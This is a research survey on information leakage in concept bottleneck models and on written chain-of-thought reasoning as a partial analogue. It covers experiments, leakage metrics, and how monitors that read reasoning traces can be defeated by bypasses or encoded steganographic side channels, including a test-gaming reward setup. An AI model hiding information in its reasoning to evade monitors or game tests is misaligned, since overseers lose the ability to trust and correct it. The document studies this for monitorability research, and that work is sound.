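# Written Reasoning as a Concept Bottleneck: Leakage, Encoded Side Channels and Training Pressure

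## What is a concept bottleneck, and in what sense is a written reasoning trace one?

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that makes each prediction in two steps. It first estimates a short list of properties, which people have named beforehand, from an input such as a photograph. It then predicts the answer from those estimates. The named properties are its concepts, and they form a bottleneck because the second step receives nothing else about the input. Researchers were using such models in 2009 to recognise faces and animals, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook them in accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) showed how to turn almost any modern network into one with little loss of accuracy. Interest has grown quickly since then, and *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 works on the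 design.

Koh and colleagues begin with the example of a radiologist who uses a model to help grade arthritis from knee x-rays. She may want to know whether the model's grade depends on a bone spur, and whether the grade would change if she told the model that the spur was an image artifact. She can't find out from a network that maps pixels directly to a grade. A concept bottleneck model represents "bone spur" as a number in the middle of its computation, which she can read and overwrite.

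Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and people read it for much the same purpose. Like the concepts in a concept bottleneck, the written reasoning comes between the question and the answer and is in human terms. The resemblance is only partial, though, and the differences affect what readers can conclude from the text.

### A bird classifier with three concepts

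Suppose a model identifies a bird's species from a photograph by first scoring three concepts: webbed feet, hooked beak and red breast. The first part, the writer *g*, maps the photograph X to the concepts C. The second part, the reader *h*, maps C to the species Y, so the prediction is ŷ = h(g(x)). For one photograph, the writer might produce 0.96 for webbed feet, 0.03 for hooked beak and 0.05 for red breast, and the reader predicts a mallard from these scores.

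The design assumes that once the concepts are fixed, the photograph adds no information about the species, which Knab and colleagues write as y ⊥ x | c. The three concepts do not satisfy this assumption. A mallard and a greylag goose agree on all of them, so a reader that receives only the true values cannot tell the two apart. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) treats this problem, called concept incompleteness, as typical of real datasets. Koh and colleagues used 112 yes-or-no attributes to separate 200 species. They also simplified the labels by majority vote, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as having black wings.

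A hard concept reaches the reader as yes or no, and a soft concept as a number, such as the probabilities above. This difference determines how much information can pass through. Three hard concepts allow eight patterns, so the reader can distinguish at most eight kinds of bird. Soft concepts have no such limit. A person would take both 0.96 and 0.91 to mean "webbed feet, almost certainly", but the reader can predict a mallard at one value and a goose at the other. Concept leakage is information that a concept's representation carries beyond what the concept's name and true value account for. Most of the models that Knab and colleagues survey use soft concepts.

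Training affects how much the reader can come to rely on such differences. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training on examples that each contain a photograph, its true concepts and its true species. L_C is the error on the concepts, and L_Y is the error on the species.

- In independent training, the writer learns to minimise L_C(g(x), c), while the reader separately learns to minimise L_Y(h(c), y) from the true concepts. The two parts meet only when the model goes into use. At that point, as *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes, a reader that learned from true values starts to receive estimated probabilities.
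- In sequential training, the writer learns first, in the same way. The reader then learns to minimise L_Y(h(g(x)), y), using the finished writer's estimates, so it can adapt to whatever regularities those estimates contain.
- In joint training, both parts learn together to minimise L_Y(h(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c). Errors about the species now change the writer as well as the reader.

The weight λ sets how much the concept labels count in joint training. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer is not trained to match the named concepts. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training. On the bird photographs, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of the test set, compared with 24.0% for the independent model, 24.3% for the sequential model and 17.5% for an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues note that joint training can modify the concepts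 to improve the prediction. This improves accuracy but weakens the link between a concept and its name.

The radiologist's correction is an example of test-time intervention, in which someone replaces the model's estimate of a concept with another value and reruns the reader. Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by copying in the annotated values. On the x-rays, where grades run from 0 to 3, correcting two of ten concepts cut the typical error (root mean square) from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave the best results when all ten concepts were corrected, and slightly worse results than the other two regimes when none were, as expected of a reader trained on true values. Putting the true concept values into a joint model with a very small λ made its grades slightly worse, because its reader had learned to use numbers that no longer matched the concepts they were named for.

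Correcting a soft concept requires choosing what value to substitute. In the sequential and joint bird models, the reader received raw scores with no fixed scale, so no single number meant "yes". For "yes", Koh and colleagues substituted a value near the top of the score's range in training. They suspected that this workaround was part of why intervention worked less well on those models.

### Language models that reason in writing

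A language model is a neural network that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To generate a passage, software repeatedly picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) defines reasoning models as language models that produce an explicit chain of thought, often many steps long, before the final answer. This intermediate text is the reasoning trace. For example, a reasoning model asked how many pens are in 17 boxes of 24 might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then answer 408.

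Developers often improve these models by reinforcement learning. The model generates attempts at a task, a program or a person scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, built such a task from short Python exercises. The model receives an exercise with two tests, and its reward depends only on whether its code passes both. The experimenters use a third, hidden test to check whether the code solves the general problem or merely returns the two expected values.

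That reward does not score the trace. Training still changes the trace, because the same network writes both the trace and the code, and the code that follows partly depends on the trace. This is indirect optimization pressure. The pressure becomes direct when the reward includes a score for the trace itself, such as a monitor's verdict.

A monitor is a person or a model that reads the trace to judge what the reasoning model is doing. In Anwar and colleagues' formal definition, a monitor takes the prompt and the trace and returns the probability that the output has some attribute, such as being code rigged to pass the tests. A monitor mostly has to rely on the text's surface meaning, which is what a competent reader who knows no private code would take it to say. Its verdict is useful only if that meaning is related to how the model produces the output.

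Anwar and colleagues also draw the dependencies between the parts. With X for the prompt, Z for the trace and O for the output, a reasoning model compares with a concept bottleneck model as follows:

- Concept bottleneck model: X → C → Y
- Reasoning model: X → Z, then (X, Z) → O

| | Concept bottleneck model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | A network *g* that turns the input into concepts | A language model that turns the prompt into a trace |
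| Bottleneck | A fixed list of named concepts, soft or hard | Ordinary text of varying length |
| Reader | A second network *h*, which receives the concepts only | The same language model, which receives the prompt and the trace |
| Training signal | Labels for the concepts and for the answer | A reward for the output, and sometimes for the trace |
| Intervention | Overwrite a concept and rerun *h* | Shorten or alter the trace and let the model answer |

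The reasoning model differs from the bird classifier in two rows of the table. A trace usually has no counterpart to the concept labels, because nobody has a list of the true values for its sentences. Training with an answer-only reward therefore resembles joint training with λ set to zero. But a language model learns from a great deal of human writing before any reward training, so its words start out with their ordinary meanings, whereas the units in a bird classifier's middle layer get their meanings only from the labels.

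The other row concerns the reader. A reasoning model still has access to the prompt when it answers. Koh and colleagues described this design in 2020, in models that predict concepts from the input and then predict the answer from both the input and the concepts. They distinguished such models from concept bottleneck models because nobody can intervene cleanly on one concept when the direct route from the input may also be using it. By their definition, a reasoning model is not a concept bottleneck model.

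Experiments that intervene on traces have to account for the model's access to the prompt. *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a test called *Early Answering*, which gives the model the question with progressively more of the trace and records its answer each time. If the answers move towards the final one as steps are added, the trace is more likely to be guiding the answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) examines whether models recover from errors in their traces. Some recoveries are unfaithful, meaning that the text gives no valid argument for the conclusion. A reasoning model can recover in this way because it can return to the prompt, whereas a bird classifier's reader has no photograph to go back to.

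The bird classifier's concepts restrict information, because whatever they omit about the photograph never reaches the reader. A trace cannot restrict information about the prompt in this way, since the reader already has the prompt. The trace instead supplies intermediate results, like the 340 and the 68, that the model need not compute again. If the network can multiply 17 by 24 in a single pass, it does not need the written steps. A trace is most like a concept bottleneck when a problem takes more dependent steps than the network can perform before it has to produce a token, because the answer then has to draw on intermediate results in the text.

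### Around the text, or inside it

Because there are two routes to the answer, the surface meaning of a trace can fail to explain the output in two ways. One is a bypass, in which the model computes the answer without depending on the trace. In that case, the model would get 408 directly from the prompt, and the lines about 340 and 68 would play no part in the computation, even if they were correct. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* makes the same distinction between a trace that contributes to the computation and one that serves mainly as a rationalisation after the fact.

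In an encoded side channel, by contrast, the answer does depend on the text, but on something other than its surface meaning. This is closer to concept leakage, where an observer takes "webbed feet: 0.96" as a statement about feet while the label predictor uses the exact number to tell ducks from geese.

The two failures respond differently to changes in the text. If the model bypasses the trace completely, replacing the trace with a false one would not change the answer. If the trace contains an encoded side channel, a careful rewording could make the answer worse even though the surface meaning stays the same. A monitor cannot find a bypassed computation by reading the trace more closely, because the text does not contain it, but a reader who knew how to interpret encoded information could recover it from the text. Both failures can occur in one trace, where some steps have no effect on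 the answer and others carry more information than they appear to.

The sources use terms differently. Koh and colleagues use "side channel" for a direct connection from input to answer, which this report calls a bypass. Espinosa Zarlenga counts such connections as a form of leakage. That is reasonable for image classifiers, because designers add the connection on purpose to make up for missing concepts. In a reasoning model the connection is always there, and using one word for both leakage and bypass would obscure whether the text affects the answer.

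Steganography means hiding a message in something that looks innocent. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) draws a finer distinction, between hiding a known piece of information in a text, reasoning that is openly illegible, and steganographic reasoning, in which the model does its actual reasoning in text that looks like something else. All three would be encoded side channels if the answer drew on them, but they differ considerably in difficulty. According to the paper, there was no known earlier demonstration of steganographic reasoning in this strict sense.

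### Where the comparison comes from

People suspected that reasoning text might carry hidden information before today's reasoning models existed. *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, a 2022 forum post, gives an early version of the argument. Language offers many ways to express the same content, so the choice of wording can vary with something else, and training rewards whatever improves the final result. The argument does not assume any intention to deceive, since chance correlations between wording and success would be enough if training kept reinforcing them. In the comments, one reader pointed to his own earlier proposals about systems that take written notes, including one on how to prevent hidden messages in the notes.

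Another commenter raised an objection that still applies. A model that knows a relevant fact at the first step can simply write it down, so it is unclear why training would favour hiding it. The post's example avoids this problem because the model has access to a useful clue only at the first step, and using the clue amounts to cheating. This resembles the bird classifier, whose reader never receives the photograph, more than it resembles a reasoning model that can look back at its prompt. For such a reasoning model, the case for encoding needs an additional reason, such as a penalty on stating the fact openly.

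Knab and colleagues describe a "structural parallel" between chain-of-thought reasoning and concept bottleneck models, both of which put a readable step between the input and the answer. They note that concepts are more constrained than a reasoning trace, because a trace is free language while concepts have names and values that a person can set. They do not ask in that discussion whether leakage has a counterpart in text.

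*Universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck*, an Alignment Forum post, connects concept bottlenecks to chain-of-thought reasoning. In classifiers trained on the same bird photographs, joint training put extra information about the species into the concept layer. Separately trained models did this in such similar ways that the part of one model that predicts species from concepts could use another model's concepts. The post suggests that if steganography arose in chain-of-thought reasoning, it might take natural forms that separate models would share. It calls this result just one datapoint, and networks that had not been pretrained on other images did not show the same agreement. Unlike a language model writing a reasoning trace, the bird models also had no second route from input to output, so any information missing from the named concepts could reach the species prediction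 only through the concept layer.

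## How do human-named concepts come to carry information their names do not mention?

A network that checks a photograph for webbed feet first computes a score, which depends on how far the photograph lies from a decision surface, the boundary the network has learned between photographs with and without webbed feet. Two photographs can both lie on the "yes" side but at different distances from the boundary. Because the network computes this distance from the whole image, it usually also varies with other things, such as the species or the background. A soft concept passes the distance on to the reader and so can carry information about these other things, whereas a hard concept passes on only the "yes" or "no".

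### Four clusters and one concept

*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) reduces the problem to points on a plane that fall into four clusters. Each point has one yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no answer that the reader must predict.

| Centre of the cluster | True concept | True answer | Soft score at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
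| (−1, −2) | no | no | 0.12 |
| (1, −1) | no | yes | 0.27 |
| (1, 1) | yes | no | 0.73 |
| (−1, 2) | yes | yes | 0.88 |

The true concept doesn't help predict the answer, since half the points with each value of the concept have the answer "yes". To predict the concept, the writer needs only a line that separates the two upper clusters from the two lower ones. The scores in the table are illustrative and assume that this line is the horizontal axis and that the writer turns a point's height t into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)). A reader can recover the answer from these scores, because it is "yes" near 0.27 and 0.88 and "no" near 0.12 and 0.73. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 gives each "yes" cluster the same score as a "no" cluster, so the reader can then only guess.

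In Lockhart and colleagues' experiment, with points scattered around each centre, the reader was right 85.6% of the time with soft scores and 49.5% with hard ones. The reader did not need a sophisticated decoder to use the leaked information. It looked up the three training points with the most similar scores and took the majority answer.

The same geometry applies to images, although they vary in far more than two directions. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) explain in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that a soft score records where an input lies along the direction perpendicular to the concept's decision surface. Each further concept adds another direction, so a reader with several scores can locate the input within the data fairly precisely, whatever the concepts are called.

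### A writer that never saw the task

Mahinpei and colleagues tested whether the problem disappears when the writer's training has nothing to do with the final answer. The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. They gave the model just two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images. The true value of both concepts was therefore "no" for every image. Odd and even digits were equally common, so a reader given only the true values could do no better than 50%.

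The writer was trained first, without the odd-or-even labels. The reader then learned to predict those labels from the writer's probabilities and was correct on 69% of new images.

A writer that sees only the label "no" learns to give every image a low probability, but some probabilities are lower than others. Mahinpei and colleagues compared these probabilities with the first principal component of the images, the direction along which the images differ most. An image's position along this direction had a correlation of −0.72 with the score for "is a 4" and −0.67 with the score for "is a 5". A classifier that received only this position could tell odd from even 86% of the time. The two scores therefore gave the reader an imprecise measure of the position, which happened to be useful for telling odd from even. Lockhart and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller network and, by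 their description, with 3 and 4 as the missing digits. Their model reached 67.3% accuracy with soft scores and 50.5% with rounded ones.

A second experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues used artificial data with two input features and three mutually exclusive concepts. A network that received the features directly was right 99.3% of the time, and a sequential concept bottleneck model was right 95.9% of the time, but predictions from the true concept values were right only 74.5% of the time. The bottleneck model's high accuracy therefore did not show that the concepts explain nearly everything about the task. Its concept predictor had mostly passed on the two features, slightly distorted. When the experimenters changed the predictor's output function to keep scores between 0 and 1, the distortion became stronger and accuracy fell to 89.5%, although the data and concepts were the same. Similarly,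 a score for "increased tremors" that predicts Parkinson's disease well does not establish that tremors and the disease are associated in the data.

The concept labels can also encourage a writer to use information beyond the named property. Because Koh and colleagues gave all birds of one species the same labels, a writer that recognises the species from any part of the picture can fill in the leg colour without looking at the legs. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) found signs of this with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a score. The maps for "leg color" missed the leg, and the maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, even in a model with independent training. This is weaker evidence than the digit experiment, because the researchers suspected that saliency methods may be ill-suited to concept bottlenecks.

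### What joint training adds

Joint training also adjusts the writer to reduce errors in the final answer. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) explain why this favours leakage in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their example is a classifier that must tell cats from dogs using the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs both have fur and tails, so the true concepts don't help.

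Suppose the writer gives fur and tail a probability of 0.95 each for every animal. It could instead give 0.96 to fur and 0.94 to tail for cats, and the reverse for dogs. The concept error, measured as usual by the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities, rises from 0.1026 to 0.1027. The reader can now identify the animal by checking which score is larger, so its error can fall from 0.69, the value for a coin toss, towards zero. Joint training therefore favours this change unless the weight λ on the concept error is in the thousands. A person looking at the scores would still conclude that the animal has fur and a tail.

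Margeloiu and colleagues looked for this effect in the knee x-rays from Koh and colleagues' study. They trained models with only one of the ten clinical concepts in the bottleneck. One concept carries little information about the arthritis grade, so such a model should predict the grade poorly. For comparison, they measured how well that concept's true value predicts the grade. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in the predicted grade, with the range over the ten concepts in the middle column.

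| Reader's input | One concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Estimates, independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Estimates, sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Estimates, joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

With joint training, the model's value for a single concept predicted the target with much smaller error than the concept's true value could. The best single concept predicted almost as well as all ten together, whereas the true values predicted much better together than individually. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that in the joint model "there is no concept bottleneck".

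They also argued that neither independent nor sequential training rewards putting the answer into the concept layer, and that both did about as well as the true concept. The digit experiment later showed that sequential training can leak anyway. The x-ray figures are also compatible with a small leak, since the sequential error is below the independent error for all ten concepts, by 0.01 to 0.08. But a reader that only adjusts to systematic errors in the writer's estimates would produce the same pattern, and this experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations.

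Havasi and colleagues varied λ on the bird photographs. They counted a model's concepts as correct only if all 112 were right at once.

| Weight λ on the concept error | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |

In their view, a model can name the species while getting the concepts wrong only if the concepts leak. The last row is weaker evidence of leakage than it looks. If errors on different attributes were independent, a model that got each attribute right 94% of the time would get all 112 right in only about 0.1% of photographs, even though its scores would still mostly measure the attributes they are named after. The first two rows are stronger evidence, since species accuracy rose by seven points while concept accuracy stayed the same. Checking a model's concepts against their labels would not have revealed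 any difference. Havasi and colleagues revealed one by replacing the estimates with the true values, which made the sequential and joint models worse because it also removed the leaked information.

### When the concepts leave something out

The cats and dogs, like the mallard and the goose, are a case of concept incompleteness, so they violate the assumption that the label is independent of the input given the concepts (y ⊥ x | c). Havasi and colleagues describe this assumption as a limit on hard models. If it fails, a model with hard concepts cannot match an ordinary network, but a model with soft concepts can make up the difference through leakage.

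Mahinpei and colleagues built a task in which they knew exactly what information the model's concepts left out. They drew three numbers independently from a bell curve centred on zero and computed seven features from them as the model's input. Each of the three concepts recorded whether one of the numbers was positive, and the answer was "yes" if at least two were. They then trained a joint model with only the first two concepts in its bottleneck and no label for the third.

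They report AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" example scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" example, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

What the first two true concepts can achieve follows from counting cases. Half the time they agree, and the answer is then certain. Otherwise the third number decides, and the reader can only guess. A "yes" example and a "no" example are therefore tied only when both come from the undecided half, which happens a quarter of the time. Counting those ties as half gives an AUC of 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. A network trained on the two true concepts reached exactly this value, with an accuracy of 75%. (The paper puts the highest possible accuracy at about 83%, but the same count gives 75%.)

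The concept bottleneck model reached an AUC of 0.999. Its reader received only two scores, named after the first and second numbers, so information about the third number must have passed through them. Each score on its own predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, although the three numbers were independent. The scores also still predicted their own concepts well, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98.

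Mahinpei and colleagues added a third, unlabelled score to the bottleneck so that the model could put the missing information there, and hoped that it would represent the third number. It did not do so reliably. Over repeated runs it predicted the missing concept with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4, and in some runs it also carried information about the two named concepts. That average is hard to interpret, because an unlabelled score has no fixed direction, and an AUC near 0 means that the score ranks the examples almost perfectly in reverse. The two named scores still predicted the missing concept with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69, lower than before but well above chance (0.5). The loss had no term that directed the missing concept to the unlabelled score or kept it out of the named ones.

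Even when a model had labels for all three concepts, each concept's score predicted the other two with an AUC between 0.63 and 0.67. Espinosa Zarlenga calls this inter-concept leakage, because one concept's score carries information about another, and distinguishes it from task leakage, in which a score carries information about the answer. In the two-concept model, the leak about the missing number was leakage of both kinds.

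Another remedy, concept whitening, forces the concepts' representations to be uncorrelated during training. Mahinpei and colleagues applied it to digits from 1 to 6, where the task was to decide whether a digit is below 4. They labelled the concepts "is a 1" and "is a 2" but left out "is a 3". The trained model passed all three of the method's own tests of purity. Yet a small network given any single dimension of the concept layer could predict each of the three concepts with over 95% accuracy.

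A model can pass the purity tests and still leak for two reasons. First, the tests summarise each dimension as one number, but each dimension in this model is a grid of values, which can contain much that the number omits. Second, uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If a number is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, it has no correlation with its square, although it determines the square completely. The result comes from a single run, which the researchers chose because the model had learned both labelled concepts well. In most runs it learned only one well. The result therefore shows that a model can leak despite passing the tests, but not how often this happens.

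Leakage can also occur when the concepts are complete. Havasi and colleagues found a gap between soft and hard models on the bird data, even though the 112 attributes are enough to determine the species. They attribute the gap to writers that predict each concept separately. If an animal might have either fur or scales, such a writer may assign each a probability of one half. If the two are treated as separate yes-or-no concepts, these probabilities also allow an animal with both or neither. A reader trained on the probabilities can learn that the pair means "one or the other".

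### Meaningless concepts, soft and hard

The concepts in the digit experiment, "is a 4" and "is a 5", are at least about digits. To test whether this mattered, Mahinpei and colleagues replaced them with random concepts. Each random concept was a randomly weighted sum of the pixel values, with the value "yes" if the sum fell below a random threshold. The images showed only the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, and the reader again had to tell odd from even. The accuracies are averages over ten runs.

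| Number of random concepts | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that received all 784 pixels reached 99% accuracy. With a hundred meaningless soft concepts, most of that information passed through the bottleneck.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in many recent models. In these models, a large pretrained network turns the image into a list of numbers f(x). The writer multiplies this list by a matrix of weights W_c to get the concept scores, and the reader multiplies the scores by another matrix W_f. The prediction is therefore W_f W_c f(x). The two matrices are equivalent to a single matrix W, so with enough concepts the model can act as an ordinary linear classifier, whatever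 the concepts are called. When the concepts were random strings of letters, or terms from Roman law, such models still classified over 85% of the photographs correctly on ImageNet100, a collection with 100 classes. This is an extreme form of leakage, because altering the concept scores would still change the answer. The paper describes it as bypassing the bottleneck, which is a different sense of "bypass" from the one used for reasoning traces.

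Random hard concepts did worse than soft ones, but far better than chance. Each yes-or-no value shows only which side of a cut an image lies on, but many cuts together divide the images into small regions. If one region contains mostly odd digits, the reader can learn that. Eleven yes-or-no values allow 2,048 patterns, more than the 2,000 images in the training set.

Researchers disagree about whether to call this leakage. Lockhart and colleagues hold that rounding the scores prevents leakage completely, and Havasi and colleagues also describe hard models as resistant to it. In *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) cite the random-concept experiment as evidence against this view. They distinguish soft leakage, which passes through the probabilities, from hard leakage, in which irrelevant yes-or-no concepts together convey the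 class.

Much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions of leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as the information about the answer that soft concepts add to hard ones, so under this definition a hard concept cannot leak. If leakage instead means information beyond a concept's name and true value, a correct yes or no does not leak by itself, but a wrong one can. If a writer regularly answers "webbed feet" for one species that lacks them, a reader trained on the writer's answers could learn to recognise that species by the mistake. Havasi and colleagues avoid this problem by training the reader of their hard model only on true values. The random concepts demonstrate that even correct answers to irrelevant questions can identify an input when there are enough of them, so a person who reads a list of concept names may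 badly misjudge what the list reveals.

Rounding also discards information that a soft score is supposed to carry. In another of Lockhart and colleagues' point sets, all the points with the answer "no" lie where two clusters overlap, so nobody could determine their concept. A score near one half correctly reflects that uncertainty, which also predicts the answer. The reader reached 99.7% with soft scores and 51.9% with hard ones. Soft scores can mix this legitimate uncertainty with unrelated facts about the input, and we cannot tell from a single score how much of each it contains.

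### Leakage with and without an incentive

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that the usual training objective contains nothing to keep extra information out of the concepts. The concept error falls when a concept's representation predicts the concept well, and it does not rise if the representation also predicts something else. In statistical terms, training pushes each representation to be sufficient (to hold all the information about its concept) but does not push it to be minimal (to hold nothing more). In the worst case, a single concept's representation could encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the objective.

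This makes leakage possible under any of the three training regimes, but the incentives differ. In joint training, extra information that improves the answer lowers the total error, so training rewards the writer for passing it on. In sequential training, the extra information is a by-product of how the writer computes its scores, and training rewards only the reader, for using it. In independent training, the reader learns from true values, so it cannot learn what the extra information means, though the scores may still contain it. This fits Havasi and colleagues' finding that corrections on the bird photographs improved independent models but made sequential and joint models worse.

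Almudévar and colleagues also tested whether concept layers retain information that doesn't help with the answer. They used two image collections, MPI3D and Shapes3D, which record the factors that produced each image. The task was to name an object's shape. They withheld some factors from the concept labels and divided these into ones they treated as relevant to the task, such as wall colour, and ones they treated as irrelevant, such as orientation. They then estimated how much of the uncertainty about a withheld factor the concept layer removes, beyond what the true concepts explain. Their variant of the model adds a penalty for retaining anything except the concept.

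| Collection and model | Relevant factors | Irrelevant factors |
|---|---|---|
| MPI3D, ordinary network | 35.0% | 11.3% |
| MPI3D, concept bottleneck model | 28.1% | 7.4% |
| MPI3D, weak penalty | 10.7% | 0.0% |
| Shapes3D, ordinary network | 45.5% | 42.7% |
| Shapes3D, concept bottleneck model | 18.1% | 20.6% |
| Shapes3D, weak penalty | 2.5% | 0.0% |

Training on concepts reduced the surplus information in both collections but did not remove it. On Shapes3D, the concept bottleneck model retained about as much information on the irrelevant factor as on the relevant ones. Leakage can therefore occur without a reward, so finding it in a model does not show that training selected for it. The two columns do not reliably measure the incentive, because some factors may be easier to detect in an image than others.

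The penalty separates the two kinds of leakage more clearly. Keeping an irrelevant factor does not reduce the error on the answer, and even the weakest penalty removed all measurable trace of it. Some information about the relevant factors remained under that penalty, because it still helped the model name the shape. A strong penalty removed this information too, and accuracy on MPI3D fell from 99.9% to 24.9%.

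## How can information beyond the stated meaning be measured?

Most of the experiments on leakage inferred it when a reader was more accurate than the true concepts should have allowed. But accuracy is hard to compare between tasks, and it depends on how good the reader is. Information theory provides a common unit, the bit, and a precise definition of leakage for named concepts. Reasoning traces need a different definition because they have no concept labels.

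### Bits, and a coin that leaks

The entropy of a quantity Y, written H(Y), measures how uncertain Y is. If Y takes each value y with probability p(y), then H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, since "heads" is usually the right guess, and a coin with two heads has zero.

Mutual information is the average amount by which learning Z reduces uncertainty about Y. It is written I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before learning Z and H(Y | Z) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a witness reports a fair coin toss correctly 90% of the time, whichever way it lands, the report provides 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the toss. Mutual information is zero only when two quantities are independent, so it also detects dependence that correlation misses. For example, a number equally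 likely to be −1, 0 or 1 has zero correlation with its square but shares 0.92 bits of information with it.

A measure of leakage should leave out whatever the concept legitimately reveals about the answer. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* therefore conditions on the hard concepts:

I(Y; soft concepts | hard concepts) = H(Y | hard concepts) − H(Y | soft concepts, hard concepts)

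Suppose the answer Y is a fair coin toss that has nothing to do with the model's only concept. The writer produces these scores:

| | Y is heads | Y is tails |
|---|---|---|
| Concept is true | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Concept is false | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Every score for a true concept is above 0.5 and every score for a false one is below it, so the writer predicts the concept perfectly. The hard concept gives no information about the coin, so H(Y | hard) is 1 bit. H(Y | soft, hard) is zero because each of the four score values occurs with only one outcome of the coin. The leakage is therefore 1 bit, which a check of concept accuracy would not detect.

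The tree-based method estimates this quantity with a decision tree, which sorts examples into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree first uses only hard concepts. Each final group may then split again on a soft score, and the resulting fall in entropy is the estimated leak. In the coin example, the group with a true concept is half heads and half tails. Splitting it at a soft score of 0.75 separates heads from tails completely, which lowers entropy by 1 bit. The second stage uses the same minimum group size as the first, so it cannot lower entropy simply by cutting the data more finely. The method also shows which examples the leak affects and which score carries it.

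### Measures for models with labelled concepts

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, 2025) estimate a closely related quantity, I(Y; predicted concepts | true concepts). They train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts alone and another to predict it from both the true and predicted concepts. Each classifier's log loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the correct answer. This loss approximates the entropy that remains in the answer given the classifier's inputs, so the first loss minus the second estimates the leakage. For example, losses of 1.0 and 0.4 bits would give an estimate of 0.6 bits.

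Conditioning on the true concepts matters when a model passes on only "yes" or "no". If the model regularly gives a wrong answer for one species, Makonnen and colleagues' measure counts what the mistake reveals as leakage, but the tree-based definition does not.

To test their estimator, Makonnen and colleagues generated data in which they controlled the amount of leakage. Some input features determined the true concepts. The others affected the answer and also went into the "predicted" concepts, which the researchers constructed themselves. As more features went into the true concepts, fewer were left to leak, and the estimate fell as expected in nearly every configuration. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, gave the most consistent results. Random forests, another tree-based method, often produced negative estimates, although mutual information cannot be negative. This can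 happen because each loss includes the classifier's own error, and the classifier with more inputs may make the larger error.

In a preliminary test on jointly trained soft models, the estimated leakage also fell as the weight λ on the concept error rose. Both tests check the direction of the estimates but not their size, so they better support comparing similar models than claiming that a particular model leaks, say, 0.6 bits.

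Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, divide leakage into extra information about the answer and extra information about the other concepts, and define a score for each. With cᵢ for a concept's true value and ĉᵢ for the model's estimate, the scores are:

- Concepts-task leakage (CTL): [I(ĉᵢ; Y) − I(cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y)
- Interconcept leakage (ICL): I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))

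They set negative values to zero and average over the concepts. In the coin example, CTL is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, its maximum.

Subtracting the concept's true information differs slightly from conditioning on it. By the chain rule of information theory, I(ĉ; Y) − I(c; Y) = I(Y; ĉ | c) − I(Y; c | ĉ), where the first term on the right is the leak and the second is the true concept's information about the answer that the estimate has lost. A badly learned concept can therefore leak and still have a CTL of zero. Both scores also miss information that several concepts carry only in combination, because they consider one concept or one pair at a time.

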